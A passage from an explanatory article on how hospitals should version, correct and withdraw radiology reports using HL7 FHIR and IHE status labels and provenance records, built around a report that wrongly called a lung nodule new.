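If the hospital corrects a report, a link that doesn't specify a version may lead to the corrected text. An investigator then couldn't see what the doctor read when ordering the January CT. HL7 requires a version number in a provenance link when the version matters, but it doesn't require all systems to keep versions. HL7 keeps that exception in the ballot version of the next FHIR release.

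### Correcting and withdrawing the entries

HL7's *Diagnostic Report Status* defines several labels for a report that changes after it is final:

| Status | Meaning | Fit with the October 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Amended | Someone changed the final report in any way | Correct, but vague |
| Corrected | The change fixes an error | Best fit |
| Appended | Someone added text and left the rest unchanged | "New" would remain in the original text |
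| Entered in error | Someone withdrew the report, which should never have existed | Poor fit, because the scan and measurement are real |

"Entered in error" would better suit a report on the wrong patient or Annie's false summary. But if the report has already led to real-world activity, HL7 tells users to choose "cancelled" instead, which it defines as a report that is unavailable because nobody started or completed the measurement. That label would be misleading for a signed report that had already led to another scan.

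Imaging systems may not use the more precise labels. A development version of *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a reporting format from IHE, requires the status "amended" for additions to a report. IHE, a group that promotes common use of health data standards, says another format may cover "corrected" and "appended", but this one does not. In a system that supported only this format, the status wouldn't show whether a radiologist had added a harmless detail or taken back the word "new", so the correction should state at the top of the report what was wrong.

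When a hospital withdraws a whole report, it also has to withdraw the individual findings. HL7's draft guidance for laboratory reports advises marking the report and its results as entered in error together, and replacing the text with a notice such as "This report has been withdrawn". The same practice would make sense in radiology, because software could otherwise go on reading "new nodule" from a stored finding after the hospital had withdrawn the report.

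The correction needs its own provenance. Moehrke's *Correction Example* shows how to record which entry was revised or removed, the reason and the supporting evidence. In one example, an AI system detects an error, and a new allergy entry replaces the faulty one. For the nodule, the correction could cite the 2024 CT as evidence and give the unlinked patient number as the reason. This would help the hospital find other patients with the same problem.

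Links lead only to entries in systems that store the links. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI tools put results for one chest CT in different places. One writes to the image archive, another posts a risk score to its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. A correction to the report might reach none of these. It also wouldn't change a sentence that a doctor had copied into a clinic letter, or a printed report at the patient's home. Staff would have to search for copied wording, contact the doctors who received the report, and tell the patient that the nodule was already there in 2024.
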